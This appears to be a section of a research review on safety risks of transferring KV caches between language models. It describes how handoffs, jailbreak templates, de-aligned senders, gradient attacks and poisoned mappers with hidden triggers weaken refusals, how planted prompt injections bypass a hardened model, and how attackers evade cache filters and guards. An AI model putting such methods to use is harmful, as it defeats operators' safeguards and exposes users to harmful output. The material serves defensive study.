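Variants of the same model can differ in which requests they refuse, and when one variant reads a request for another, it can affect whether the other answers. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied variants of one base model, which can use each other's caches without a mapper. According to Baser and colleagues, it measured how safety changed when one variant reused another's cache with no attacker involved, and proposed a correction called VReparo. In November, Baser and colleagues studied the same question in models of different sizes and families, and added attackers.

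### Refusals can travel with the cache

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, cite Lin and colleagues for the finding that continuing from a base model's cache can remove a fine-tuned model's intended safety behavior. Their own experiments help explain why. They used adapters to fine-tune three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. Then they let the original model continue from the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

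Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly moved with the cache. When the original model continued from the cache of a model fine-tuned to have one of these habits, it showed the habit too. When the fine-tuned model continued from the original model's cache, it mostly lost the habit. Skills such as converting sentences into a formal notation generally stayed with the model that wrote the answer. A receiver could therefore lose its refusals while keeping its abilities.

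The effect came mostly from a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the fixed text that separates chat turns. For some habits, including a tendency to give harmful advice, the last token of the prompt made a large difference. In Baser and colleagues' handoffs, the receiver processes that token itself, so it might keep some of its own behavior. The fine-tuning was also light, and models relied less on their own cache when the training was stronger, so we can't predict from these results how much of a commercial model's safety training would disappear.

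Tests of answer quality can miss such a change. When Liu and colleagues reused a variant's whole cache unchanged in an early version of DroidSpeak, most pairs of models lost more than half of their accuracy on HotpotQA, which any developer would notice. But *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that an updated DeepSeek model scored 97.92% at a length of 32,000 tokens when it continued from its predecessor's cache, exactly as it did with its own. That test measured how well the model retrieves information from a long text, so it provides no evidence about refusals.

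In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed caches by storing each number in fewer bits. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. A receiver can also refuse where it would not have done so on its own. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, caches translated between two Qwen models of the same shape matched native quality except for refusals inherited from the sender, which occurred at a rate of 6%.

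### How Baser and colleagues measured the change

Baser and colleagues used one pair of models from each of three families, with the smaller model as sender: Qwen3 (14B to 32B), Llama 3 (3B to 8B) and Ministral 3 (8B to 14B). They connected each pair with each of four mappers, which were NVIDIA's ridge mapper, its neural-network variant (MLP), CacheBridge and SwaT. They left out KV-Lingo because it has no public code. For each pair, they fitted every mapper once on educational web pages and once on chat conversations, giving 24 settings in total.

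None of these mappers is designed to preserve refusals. Heo and colleagues, for example, chose the number of sender layers for the ridge mapper based on accuracy on four benchmarks. The mappers also lower the receiver's scores, by 3.0 to 14.4 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and by up to 46 points on GSM8K.

For Ministral 8B to 14B, however, Baser and colleagues got much better results than NVIDIA, whose mapper had kept only about 42% of the receiver's accuracy. They traced that loss to how the position encoding was handled. After they reapplied the receiver's own encoding, the ridge mapper reached 68.4% on MMLU and 73.6% on GSM8K, compared with the receiver's native scores of 72.2% and 88.0%.

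The main test was HarmBench, with 240 harmful requests. An automatic classifier decided whether each answer complied. Each receiver answered every request twice, once after reading it itself and once from the sender's translated cache, and the researchers counted the requests on which the verdict changed. If 20 refusals became compliant answers and 5 compliant answers became refusals, there would be 15 more compliant answers, and the attack success rate would rise by 6.3 percentage points. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If 60 refusals became compliant answers and 45 compliant answers became refusals, the net rise would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

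A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the classifier on 91.2% of answers. Of the 797 comparisons that were significant at the 1% level, 782 held up under the second judge. The researchers did not manually check a sample of the answers written after a handoff.

The table summarizes the results. Changes are in percentage points compared with native inference, and each range covers the eight mappers for that pair.

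| | Qwen3 14B → 32B | Llama 3 3B → 8B | Ministral 3 8B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone, harmful requests answered | 18.8% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| Sender alone | 23.3% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| Change with an honest sender and no attack | −7.5 to +12.5 | −15.8 to +16.7 | +2.5 to +24.6 |
| Largest gain from a jailbreak template | +57.2 | +69.2 | +52.8 |
| Largest gain from repeated switching | +20.8 | +29.2 | +38.8 |
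| Change with a de-aligned sender | +33.3 to +42.5 | +16.3 to +40.0 | +23.8 to +45.4 |
| Best gradient attack through a mapper | 90.0% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Gradient attack on the receiver alone | 65.0% | 37.5% | 42.5% |

### Ordinary requests and an honest sender

Without any attack, the handoff significantly raised compliance with harmful requests in 13 of the 24 settings. Chance alone would produce about one significant change. The largest rise was with SwaT fitted on chats, where Ministral answered 49.6% of the requests instead of 25.0%.

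On Llama, four of the eight mappers made the receiver significantly safer. Through the ridge mapper fitted on web text, it answered 14.2% of harmful requests instead of 30.0%. With these four mappers, it refused between 4.8% and 7.2% of safe requests, compared with 6.8% natively, so it had not simply started to refuse everything. Two of the four improvements disappeared when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token. The other two, through the ridge mapper and CacheBridge fitted on web text, remained.

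An operator therefore can't infer the effect from the type of mapper. The ridge mapper fitted on web text changed compliance by +1.7 points on Qwen, −15.8 on Llama and +10.0 on Ministral.

### Published jailbreak templates

The next attacker can only send text and has no knowledge of either model or of how the system translates the cache. This attacker takes a jailbreak template that others have published, such as one that asks the model to play a role, and inserts a harmful request into it. Baser and colleagues tried ten templates on 159 of the HarmBench requests. They compared each result with the result for the same template and receiver in native inference, so the figures measure only what the handoff adds.

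The handoff made the template significantly more effective in 93 of the 240 combinations of 24 settings and ten templates, and in 79 after a correction for testing ten templates at once. Role-play worked on 26.4% of requests when Qwen3-32B read them itself and on 54.7% through the ridge mapper fitted on web text. In each family, the largest gain came through SwaT fitted on chats.

Three settings showed no gain from any template. Two of them were the Llama settings whose improvement without an attack had persisted under sampling, so those receivers seem to have become harder to jailbreak by ordinary means. They remained vulnerable to stronger attackers, and a de-aligned sender raised their compliance to 21.3 and 16.3 points above native.

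### Switching back and forth

Some products switch models mid-conversation, because the user chooses another or because software routes each request to a suitable model. An attacker may be able to trigger such switches. Baser and colleagues sent plain harmful requests and mapped the cache back and forth between the two models up to six times before the last model answered.

Switching raised compliance significantly in 16 of the 24 settings, including all eight on Ministral. Each setting was tested with six different numbers of switches, and the reported figure is the largest of the six effects, with a statistical correction for choosing the largest. With the ridge mapper fitted on chats, for example, compliance in the Qwen pair rose from 20–22.5% to 36–39% after two to five switches. MMLU accuracy stayed between 66% and 74%, and the researchers conclude that refusals eroded faster than ability.

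Their own tests of ability give reason for caution. Accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps, fell significantly in all 24 settings from the third switch onwards. After three switches through either of the Qwen CacheBridge mappers, it dropped from about 91% to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, which needs only a single token, stayed at 71.2%. A receiver that can't do school mathematics may still begin to comply with a harmful request, but its answer is less likely to be useful. The evidence is better where the effect appeared early, as on Ministral with SwaT fitted on chats, where the largest rise came after two switches.

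The models also wrote nothing between switches. In a real conversation, each model would usually write some text before the next switch and compute the cache entries for that text itself. Those entries might restore part of the model's normal behavior, or they might give the next mapper more to distort. Baser and colleagues left this for later work.

### A de-aligned sender

The most consistent attack replaces the sender with a public de-aligned copy. The attacker sends plain harmful requests and does not change the receiver or the mapper. Compliance rose in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 points on HarmBench and by 16.0 to 64.9 points on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT is a second set of 313 direct requests, which the receivers almost always refused on their own.

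On individual requests, the receiver often adopted the sender's decisions. One de-aligned Qwen3-14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B refused on its own. After the handoff, Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them. With another publisher's de-aligned copy as the sender, it answered 69 of 145 such requests. The receiver's activations also moved along its refusal direction, toward the average for harmless prompts. On a scale where 0 is the receiver's average for harmless prompts and 1 its average for harmful ones, harmful requests scored about 0.7 when the receiver read them itself and between 0.20 and 0.41 when they came from a de-aligned sender.

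An attacker with a de-aligned model can already get harmful answers directly from it. Baser and colleagues acknowledge this and instead measure how far the sender can weaken a larger model whose safety the operator relies on. The compliance rates don't show whether the harmful answers were better than the sender's own.

The operator, however, would probably not notice the substitution, because Qwen3-32B would still pass routine checks of ability. With a de-aligned sender and the ridge mapper, it scored 69.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on GSM8K, compared with 71.2% and 79.2% with an honest sender.

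Making the larger model the sender did not help. The smaller model's compliance rose by 20.8 to 59.2 points across all 24 settings when the sender was de-aligned, and still rose significantly in 15 when the sender was honest.

Pairing models from different families is not a reliable safeguard either. Baser and colleagues used Alabdulkareem and colleagues' SwaT to connect three such pairs, each with one version of SwaT fitted on web text and one on chats. A de-aligned sender raised compliance on StrongREJECT in all six cases, by 12.1 to 77.3 points. On HarmBench, two of the web-text versions caused no significant change. The largest effect of a template among these three pairs was between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the role-play template succeeded on 14.5% of requests natively and on 87.4% after the handoff.

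### Gradient access through the mapper

The strongest attacker in the study knows all the weights but can submit only text. This attacker uses gradients through the sender, the mapper and the receiver to search for a string of characters that makes the receiver comply when appended to a harmful request. The baseline is an established attack of the same kind on the receiver alone, which uses only the receiver's weights.

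For each pair, the researchers chose 40 requests that the receiver refused both on its own and after the handoff, so that any success came from the added text. The attack succeeded on 15 of the 40 (37.5%) against Llama-3.1-8B alone and on 37 (92.5%) through SwaT fitted on chats. With the same version of SwaT, the attack's success rate was 90% on the other two pairs.

These are the best results for the attacker. The handoff significantly improved the attack in 11 of the 24 settings, but in four the attack did slightly worse than it did on the receiver alone. On Qwen, the ridge mapper, CacheBridge and the neural-network mapper changed the result by between −7.5 and +7.5 points. Knowing the mapper's weights therefore helps the attacker a lot in some settings and not at all in others.

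### What the mapper learned from

The text used to fit a mapper affects how safely it works. Baser and colleagues could compare fitting on web text with fitting on chats for 12 combinations of model pair and mapper.

| Attack | Combinations in which the chat-fitted mapper gave the larger effect |
|---|---|
| Templates | 10 of 12 |
| Switching | 10 of 12 |
| No attack | 8 of 12 |
| Gradient access | 7 of 12 |
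| De-aligned sender | 6 of 12 |

The difference is clear for templates and switching, but for the last two attacks it is no larger than expected by chance. A company building a chat product would naturally fit its mapper on chats, and so would get the version more exposed to the simplest attackers.

Some of the chat-fitted mappers also drew on more of the sender's layers, so the researchers varied the number of layers separately. Through the Qwen ridge mapper with eight layers, role-play succeeded on 49.7% of requests with web text and 74.8% with chats. With 16 layers, the figures were 54.1% and 81.8%. The kind of text made a difference of 25 points or more, while doubling the layers added only four to seven. (The main experiments give 54.7% for the eight-layer web-text mapper, so differences of about five points between one fit and another may mean little.)

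It is less clear why chats have this effect. Loos and Eberle's findings suggest one explanation. Habits of response depend heavily on the fixed tokens between turns, which ordinary web pages don't contain, so a mapper fitted on chats might carry over the sender's habits more faithfully. If so, it should also make a de-aligned sender more effective, but this happened in only half of the combinations.

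Baser and colleagues showed that an attacker who can add examples to the data used to fit a mapper, or supply a finished mapper, can plant a backdoor that weakens the receiver's refusals whenever a prompt contains a chosen trigger. In the Qwen ridge mapper fitted on web text, the trigger raised compliance with harmful requests from 20.8% to between 38.3% and 49.2%, depending on how heavily they had poisoned the data. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall. Without the trigger, the receiver complied with about 13.5% of harmful requests, compared with 22.1% through a clean mapper, so a safety test that didn't include the trigger would make the poisoned mapper look safer than the clean one.

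CacheBridge resisted poisoning best. On Llama, and in one Ministral setting, poisoning it lowered the GSM8K score by at least 24 points, a drop an operator could detect. The risk is no longer hypothetical. The researchers cite a hosted service from November 2026 that fits mappers on customers' data and lets customers download them.

### Lost ability as an explanation

Across the 24 settings, mappers that lowered the receiver's GSM8K accuracy more tended to raise its compliance without an attack less (rank correlation −0.40). This is evidence against the explanation that the receiver complies more often because the mapper has made it worse at everything, including refusing. If that were the reason, the mappers that lowered accuracy the most should also have raised compliance the most.

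Individual settings show this more clearly. The largest rise in compliance without an attack, 24.6 points on Ministral, came through the mapper with the highest GSM8K score in that family, 90.4%, slightly above the receiver's native 88.0%. On Llama, two mappers each cut GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to about 44%, but one raised compliance by 13.3 points and the other lowered it by 7.9. That decrease was one of those that did not hold under sampling.

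Baser and colleagues checked the attack with a de-aligned sender more directly, by keeping the mapper the same and changing only the sender. The de-aligned sender raised compliance by 16 to 48 points more than the honest one. Damage from the mapper would affect both, so it can't account for most of this difference.

### Inherited weakness as an explanation

The receiver might instead be inheriting the sender's weaker refusals. The results for individual requests show this when the sender is de-aligned. Inheritance explains much less when the sender is honest, because the honest senders' refusals were not much weaker than the receivers'. Qwen3-14B answered 4.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests than Qwen3-32B, and the smaller Ministral answered 3.8 points more than the larger one. The smaller Llama answered 5.4 points fewer than the larger one. If the receiver behaved like the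 sender, compliance would change by about those amounts.

The observed changes were often much larger. In seven of the 13 settings where compliance rose significantly without an attack, the receiver also complied significantly more often than the sender did alone. Through the safest Llama mapper, the receiver complied with 14.2% of requests, fewer than either model did alone.

Because this check compares only overall rates, it can't rule out that the receiver answers every request that either model would answer. Its rate could then exceed both models' rates without the mapper adding any weakness of its own. Even so, the mapper would be combining the two models' failures, and an operator who tested each model separately would underestimate the risk. Inheritance can't explain the improvement on Llama either. The mapper itself seems to move the boundary between refusing and complying, in a direction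 that depends on the pair of models and the fitting data.

### An instruction the hardened model never reads

The same problem affects defenses against indirect prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. They gave such data its own role in the chat format, alongside the system and user roles, so that the model can tell a document from a request.

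In Baser and colleagues' test, Meta-SecAlign-8B received a task from a user and delegated the reading to Llama-3.2-3B, which had not had the same safety training. The smaller model prefilled the task and the outside content and returned its cache through a mapper. Meta-SecAlign-8B then wrote the answer. An attacker who knew nothing about the models had planted an instruction in the outside content.

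They used two benchmarks. In AlpacaFarm, the planted instruction was to print a particular word, and the attack succeeded if the answer began with it. The researchers combined 208 documents with eight ways of presenting the instruction. In TaskTracker, 3,000 paragraphs contained more varied tasks, such as a request for code or a harmful question, and a judge decided whether the model had carried them out. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks for the hardened model and for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B as receiver.

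| How the receiver got the content | Hardened, AlpacaFarm | Hardened, TaskTracker | Ordinary, AlpacaFarm | Ordinary, TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read it itself | 0.4 | 2.1 | 34.7 | 24.8 |
| Ridge, web text | 29.7 | 12.4 | 41.6 | 20.6 |
| Ridge, chats | 28.1 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| CacheBridge, web text | 26.2 | 6.8 | 40.4 | 11.8 |
| CacheBridge, chats | 12.5 | 10.6 | 25.4 | 19.1 |
| MLP, web text | 27.3 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 19.2 |
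| MLP, chats | 1.9 | 20.1 | 3.2 | 31.5 |
| SwaT, web text | 29.1 | 6.7 | 45.2 | 17.2 |
| SwaT, chats | 44.2 | 17.6 | 54.0 | 26.4 |
| Cache of the ordinary 8B model, no mapper | 31.9 | 19.7 | – | – |

The hardened model followed 0.4% of the planted instructions when it read the AlpacaFarm documents itself. It followed 26.2% to 29.7% when it received another model's hidden states through one of the four mappers fitted on web text, the default in the published methods. With SwaT fitted on chats, it followed 44.2%, slightly more than the 42.7% that the undefended 3B model followed on its own.

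The 1.9% success rate of AlpacaFarm attacks through the neural-network mapper fitted on chats is not reassuring, because for one type of attack the receiver refused the whole request, including the user's legitimate task, 46% to 69% of the time. On TaskTracker, the same mapper also gave the hardened model its worst result, 20.1%.

Printing a word is harmless, and the models had no tools to send data or delete files. The AlpacaFarm figures therefore measure whether the receiver obeys a stranger's instruction, which is the step that makes more serious attacks possible. On TaskTracker, which is closer to a real attack, the handoff multiplied the success rate by three to ten.

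### The control without a mapper

Those results could have come from the reader's smaller size, its lack of a defense, or errors introduced by the mapper. Baser and colleagues used a control to separate the missing defense from the other two. Meta-SecAlign-8B, the hardened model, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so it can use that model's cache directly, without a mapper. They had Llama-3.1-8B read everything and Meta-SecAlign-8B write the answer. The two models are the same size, so the only thing missing was the hardened model's own reading.

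The hardened model then followed 31.9% of the AlpacaFarm instructions, almost as many as the ordinary model's 34.7%. Its general ability changed little, with 65.0% on MMLU and 85.2% on GSM8K, compared with 63.8% and 87.2% natively. The training that made it resistant was still in its weights, but had little effect on a cache that another model had computed.

On AlpacaFarm, the defense normally lowers the attack success rate by 34.3 points, from 34.7% to 0.4%. When another model did the reading in place of the hardened one, the defense lowered the rate by only 2.8 points, to 31.9%, which is 8% of the normal reduction. On TaskTracker, it kept 5.1 of 22.7 points, or 22%. Most of the protection therefore depends on how the hardened model encodes what it reads, which agrees with Loos and Eberle's finding that trained habits are mostly in the cache.

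A small part of the protection does seem to remain in how the hardened model writes. Given the same kind of mapped cache, it followed fewer instructions than the ordinary model in every row of the table. On TaskTracker the reduction was between a third and three fifths. This helps, but it is far from the near-complete protection an operator would expect from the model's published results.

Inherited weakness therefore explains the prompt injection results. The hardened receiver becomes roughly as easy to deceive as the model that does the reading. An operator might do better to harden the cheap model that reads outside content, but the defense would still have to work after the hidden states pass through the mapper, which Baser and colleagues did not test.

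They also reused mappers fitted for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B without refitting them for Meta-SecAlign-8B. A mapper fitted on the hardened model's own caches, with examples of untrusted data in their separate role, might preserve more of the defense. Refitting alone probably won't be enough, though, since the defense also failed in the control, where there was no mapping error to correct.

The evidence comes from one pair of models and one defense. The wider study covers only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters whose caches match in head count and size. Its de-aligned senders all had their refusals removed by the same general technique. Larger commercial models might behave differently, but outsiders can't run these tests on them.

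In another design, the main model would read its trusted instructions itself and receive only the untrusted outside content as a mapped cache. None of the published mappers supports this, because they transfer the whole context at once. Baser and colleagues expect the injection defense would still fail, because the hardened model would not have encoded the untrusted content itself.

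## 2025 to November 2026: Checking and correcting a received state before use

Before the receiver uses a cache, the operator's software can look for abnormal numbers, correct them, or discard the cache and have the receiver read the original text. Signatures and watermarks can't replace these checks, because a harmful cache may come from the sender that signed or marked it.

### Filters that look for abnormal numbers

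Brito and Baquero tested several filters on their team of specialists and a coordinator. One filter, the verifier, reads only the specialists' written statements. When one specialist per question supported a false answer, the verifier rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%), so it was barely better than chance at telling them apart.

Another filter, the magnitude check, measures the cache itself. Oversized keys caused most of the damage in the earlier attacks, so the check divides the size of each specialist's keys by the median size among the other specialists. If the ratio is above 1.25, the coordinator ignores that specialist's cache, though it ignores at most one cache per question.

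| Change to one specialist's cache | Correct without the check, of 65 | Altered caches rejected | Correct with the check, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 0 | 65 | 22 |
| Multiplied by 8 | 0 | 65 | 25 |
| Random, keys of normal size | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Optimized for this question, keys of normal size | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Optimized for another question, keys of normal size | 16 | 0 | 16 |

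Without an attack, the coordinator answered 21 questions correctly, so the check fully repaired the damage from crude attacks. It rejected no honest caches. On HotPotQA, it caught all 7,405 caches damaged by each crude method, with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. But Brito and Baquero set the threshold after the fact, and the check works only if the attacker controls a single specialist. With two compromised specialists, allowing only one rejection lets many attacks through, while allowing two discards about half of the evidence. A receiver with only one sender has no other caches to compare, so its operator would need to know the normal range in advance.

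An attacker with gradient access can avoid the check by keeping the keys at a normal size. This attack reduced the coordinator's correct answers from 21 to 5, and from 47 to 16 on 100 HotPotQA questions. The check rejected nothing in either test.

Brito and Baquero then trained a classifier, called a learned sanitizer, to recognize altered caches by more than their size. The sanitizer raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 11 when the attacker didn't take it into account. When the attacker also optimized against it, the sanitizer rejected none of the 65 malicious caches. The coordinator then answered 6 questions correctly, compared with 7 when the researchers dropped the same number of specialists at random.

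This failure is hard to fix with a better classifier. A classifier computes its score from the same numbers the receiver uses, so an attacker who knows the classifier's weights can also calculate how each number affects the score. The attacker then looks for a change that harms the answer but keeps the score low. A cache contains millions of numbers, so the attacker has many changes to choose from.

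However, the optimized attack needed gradients for the specific question. When Brito and Baquero reused a change optimized for another question, 16 answers were still correct, which may not differ from the normal result. A single change optimized to work on all questions did no damage. An attacker who can't predict the receiver's input may therefore do much less harm. Brito and Baquero did not test the magnitude check against Wang and colleagues' steering directions, some of which need no gradients.

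### Fitting the mapper on refusals

If a handoff weakens refusals, the operator can also try to restore them, most simply by including refusals in the text used to fit the mapper. Baser and colleagues refitted the ridge mapper between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on web text plus 500 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal.

With a de-aligned sender, the new mapper lowered the receiver's compliance on 283 harmful requests from 51.6% to about 32%. The receiver complied with 20.5% when it read the requests itself, so the new mapper removed about 60% of the increase over that baseline. The receiver still predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before. However, the refusals used to fit the mapper came from the same two benchmarks as the test requests, so it might help less with unfamiliar kinds of request.

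This approach does not remove the whole increase, because a mapper translates what the sender computed, and a de-aligned sender's cache already reflects its tendency to comply. A more faithful translation may even preserve that tendency better.

### VReparo: moving values closer to the receiver's own

VReparo, which Lin and colleagues developed for variants of one base model, corrects a cache after the handoff. For each attention head in each layer, it learns an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant offset) that moves the received values towards those the receiver would have computed itself. During training, a penalty limits how much the map changes the values. VReparo then sets the strength of the correction by testing how often the receiver refuses safe requests.

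Baser and colleagues applied VReparo to the output of mappers between different models, which goes beyond its original purpose. It worked well against a published role-play template, whose success rate on the Qwen pair fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the 26.4% in native inference.

VReparo was much less effective against a de-aligned sender. Qwen3-32B still answered between 26.7% and 56.2% of harmful requests, compared with 18.8% natively, and Llama's compliance reached 58.8%, compared with 30.0% natively. One possible reason is that VReparo corrects only the values, so the sender's keys still direct the receiver's attention.

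An attacker with gradient access can also optimize text through VReparo, because the correction is a fixed, differentiable function. Such text succeeded on 36% of requests on Qwen and 31% to 54% on Llama. When the receiver read the same text directly, it succeeded on only 5% of requests on Qwen and 7% to 18% on Llama.

VReparo can also damage the receiver's abilities. With one Llama mapper, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42.8% to 5.6%. In tests on eight mappers with planted backdoors, VReparo's selection rule left six uncorrected. The rule may have missed them because it uses ordinary prompts without the attacker's trigger.

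### HandoffGuard: training against a hostile sender

Neither of these corrections learns from an attacker's caches. Baser and colleagues therefore built HandoffGuard, a small network that adjusts the mapped cache before the receiver uses it. For each token and layer, it computes

$$\begin{bmatrix}k\\v\end{bmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{bmatrix}k\\v\end{bmatrix}+r\,U\,\mathrm{GELU}\!\left(D\begin{bmatrix}k/\lVert k\rVert\\v/\lVert v\rVert\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

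Here k and v contain the token's keys and values across all heads. Dividing each by its length keeps only its direction. The matrix D compresses the result to 64 numbers, and GELU is a smooth function that largely suppresses the negative ones. The matrix U expands these 64 into a correction for every key and value entry, and r scales the correction to the typical size of the token's entries. In Qwen3-32B, each layer has 2,048 key and value entries per token, but HandoffGuard can change them in only 64 independent directions.

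This formula does not protect against oversized entries. If an attacker multiplies a token's keys and values by 8, their directions stay the same and r becomes 8 times as large, so the correction and the corrected entry do too. An operator would need a separate check on size.

HandoffGuard learns to make the receiver answer as it would have done if it had read the prompt itself. Training minimizes

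$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\le 32}\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot\mid x,y^*_{<t})\,\Big\|\,P\big(\cdot\mid G(\hat C),y^*_{<t}\big)\Big)$$

where x is the prompt, y* is the receiver's native answer, Ĉ is the mapped cache and G is the guard. KL measures the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities and is zero when they match. The sum covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, where a model usually either refuses or starts to help. Because the target is the native answer, the guard should restore refusals to harmful requests without adding refusals to harmless ones.

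The researchers trained two versions on 1,000 harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. Version p1 learned from an honest sender and a de-aligned one in turn. Version p2 also learned from inputs altered to make the receiver comply, as in latent adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests the receiver answered.

| Sender and guard | Ministral 3 8B → 14B | Qwen3 14B → 32B | Llama 3 3B → 8B |
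|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 25.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 |
| Honest sender, no guard | 35.0 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Honest sender, p1 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Honest sender, p2 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| De-aligned sender, no guard | 57.1 | 60.4 | 51.7 |
| De-aligned sender, p1 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| De-aligned sender, p2 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 14.6 |

With p1, compliance under a de-aligned sender came within 4.5 points of the native rate for all three pairs, and with p2 it fell below that rate. But these tests used the same de-aligned senders as training, so the results don't show how well HandoffGuard handles an unfamiliar sender.

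They did test unfamiliar mappers. On Llama, p2 still worked after they replaced the ridge mapper with CacheBridge. On Qwen with CacheBridge, p2 lowered compliance only from 55.0% to 33.8%. Retraining the guard for CacheBridge lowered compliance to 19.6%, so an operator who changes the mapper should expect to retrain the guard.

Both versions also removed most of the extra success of jailbreak templates. On Qwen with p1, for example, the success rate of role-play fell from 50.9% to 25.2%, about the native rate. The one clear exception was a template on Llama that distracts the model with unrelated tasks. The guards raised its success rate to between 45% and 62%, compared with 29.6% natively.

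### Refusing too much

Version p1 did little harm to ordinary work. Compared with the same mapper without a guard, it lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 1.8 points and raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 to 10 points. But it didn't recover all the accuracy lost through the mapper. The Llama receiver scored 79.6% on GSM8K with p1, compared with 88.8% natively.

Version p2 gets some of its safety by refusing harmless requests. On Llama, the refusal rate for safe prompts rose from 6.8% natively to 14.0% with p2. The receiver refused 87.4% of harmless requests placed in the role-play template. The researchers therefore recommend p1 as the default.

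Refusing also explains HandoffGuard's success against indirect prompt injection. The researchers applied the Llama guards to Meta-SecAlign-8B, the model hardened against planted instructions, without retraining the guards. The attack success rate on AlpacaFarm fell from 29.6% to 10.0% with p1 and to zero with p2.

| | No guard | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions followed | 29.6% | 10.0% | 0% |
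| Inputs with a planted instruction refused | 7.4% | 24.2% | 94% |
| Clean inputs refused | – | 0% | 18% |

When Meta-SecAlign-8B reads the documents itself, it usually ignores the planted instruction and completes the user's task. With p2, it almost always refuses the whole request. This prevents the attacker from taking control, but anyone who can edit a web page could stop an assistant from working with that page. The result may also depend on the attack's wording. HandoffGuard learned from harmful requests, and the receiver may treat the planted instruction, which was to print "Hacked!", as harmful. An instruction that looks harmless could be harder to stop.

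### Attackers who prepare for the guard

Baser and colleagues also tested attackers who know HandoffGuard's weights. Optimizing text through p2 worked no better than optimizing it without a guard, although these tests used only 10 or 20 requests per pair. Small changes to the sender's input embeddings succeeded less often with the guard. On Qwen, for example, the rate fell from 53% to 20%. Larger changes defeated every system, with or without a guard.

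In the strongest attack, the attacker fine-tuned the de-aligned sender so that its caches worked despite the guard. The receivers then answered 73.3% to 87.5% of harmful requests. When the attacker fine-tuned the sender without access to the guard, the rate was only 12.1% on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama.

The researchers conclude that an operator must keep the guard's weights private. That may not be enough, because an attacker who knows the receiver and the mapper could train a similar guard from the published description. They did not test whether a sender fine-tuned against this substitute would also defeat the original guard.

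The refusal direction partly explains the attack. A de-aligned sender lowered the receiver's score along this direction, and p2 restored it to between 0.68 and 0.76, close to the native value of about 0.7. The fine-tuned sender left the score between 0.71 and 0.81, but its cache made the receiver begin with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here is", and the receiver still complied. A monitor that watched only the refusal direction would therefore not flag these caches.

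### Limiting what the sender transmits

Some methods change the cache before it leaves the sender. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, trained one to protect private information. A decoder learns to reconstruct private inputs from the cache, while a transform learns to prevent this and keep the information the next agent needs:

$$\min_\phi\max_\psi\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\beta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(i)}$$

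Here φ stands for the transform's weights and ψ for the decoder's. The first loss is low when the team does its task well, and the second is low when the decoder reconstructs agent i's private input accurately. The constant β determines how much privacy counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before β, which would reward caches that are easy to decode and contradicts its own description.)

In a team of four Qwen3-4B agents, the transform lowered the decoder's success rate from 87.1% to 21.6%, while task accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 71.0%. The decoder's success rate, which the paper calls an "attack success rate", is how often an attacker recovers private inputs, not how often the attacker controls the receiver.

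There is little reason to expect the same transform to limit control. A compromised sender can skip it, and an attacker between the agents can change the cache afterwards. Even if the receiver applied the transform itself, the transform is meant to preserve whatever seems useful for the task, which can include false evidence.

Sending fewer positions probably wouldn't help much either. Beheshti and Xu describe a compression method that keeps only 10% to 20% of a cache's positions, chosen by attention. That leaves at least 200 positions in a cache of 2,000, and Brito and Baquero's attacks changed only five. Oversized keys tend to attract attention, so this method might even keep the altered positions and discard unaltered ones.

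### Whether a receiver can notice steering

A receiver might need no separate filter if it could recognize that somebody had changed its hidden states. Fonseca Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned models could often do this, explain detection with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

where v is the added vector, α is its strength and Σ describes how activations normally vary. Suppose activations typically vary by 1 along one direction and by 4 along another. A change of length 4 then has a ratio of 4 in the first direction but only 1 in the second, where it looks like normal variation. Detection on Gemma 2 9B rose steeply with strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

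Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained the models on differences between average activations, so the models learned to recognize that family of directions, not tampering in general.

| How the researchers obtained the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detected by Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic classifier | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
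| Principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues also used the principal component in one of their attacks on teams that share caches, so a receiver trained this way might miss that attack. Training also taught the models not to report random noise. This is sensible for a study of concepts, but random changes to a cache can reduce a team's accuracy to zero.

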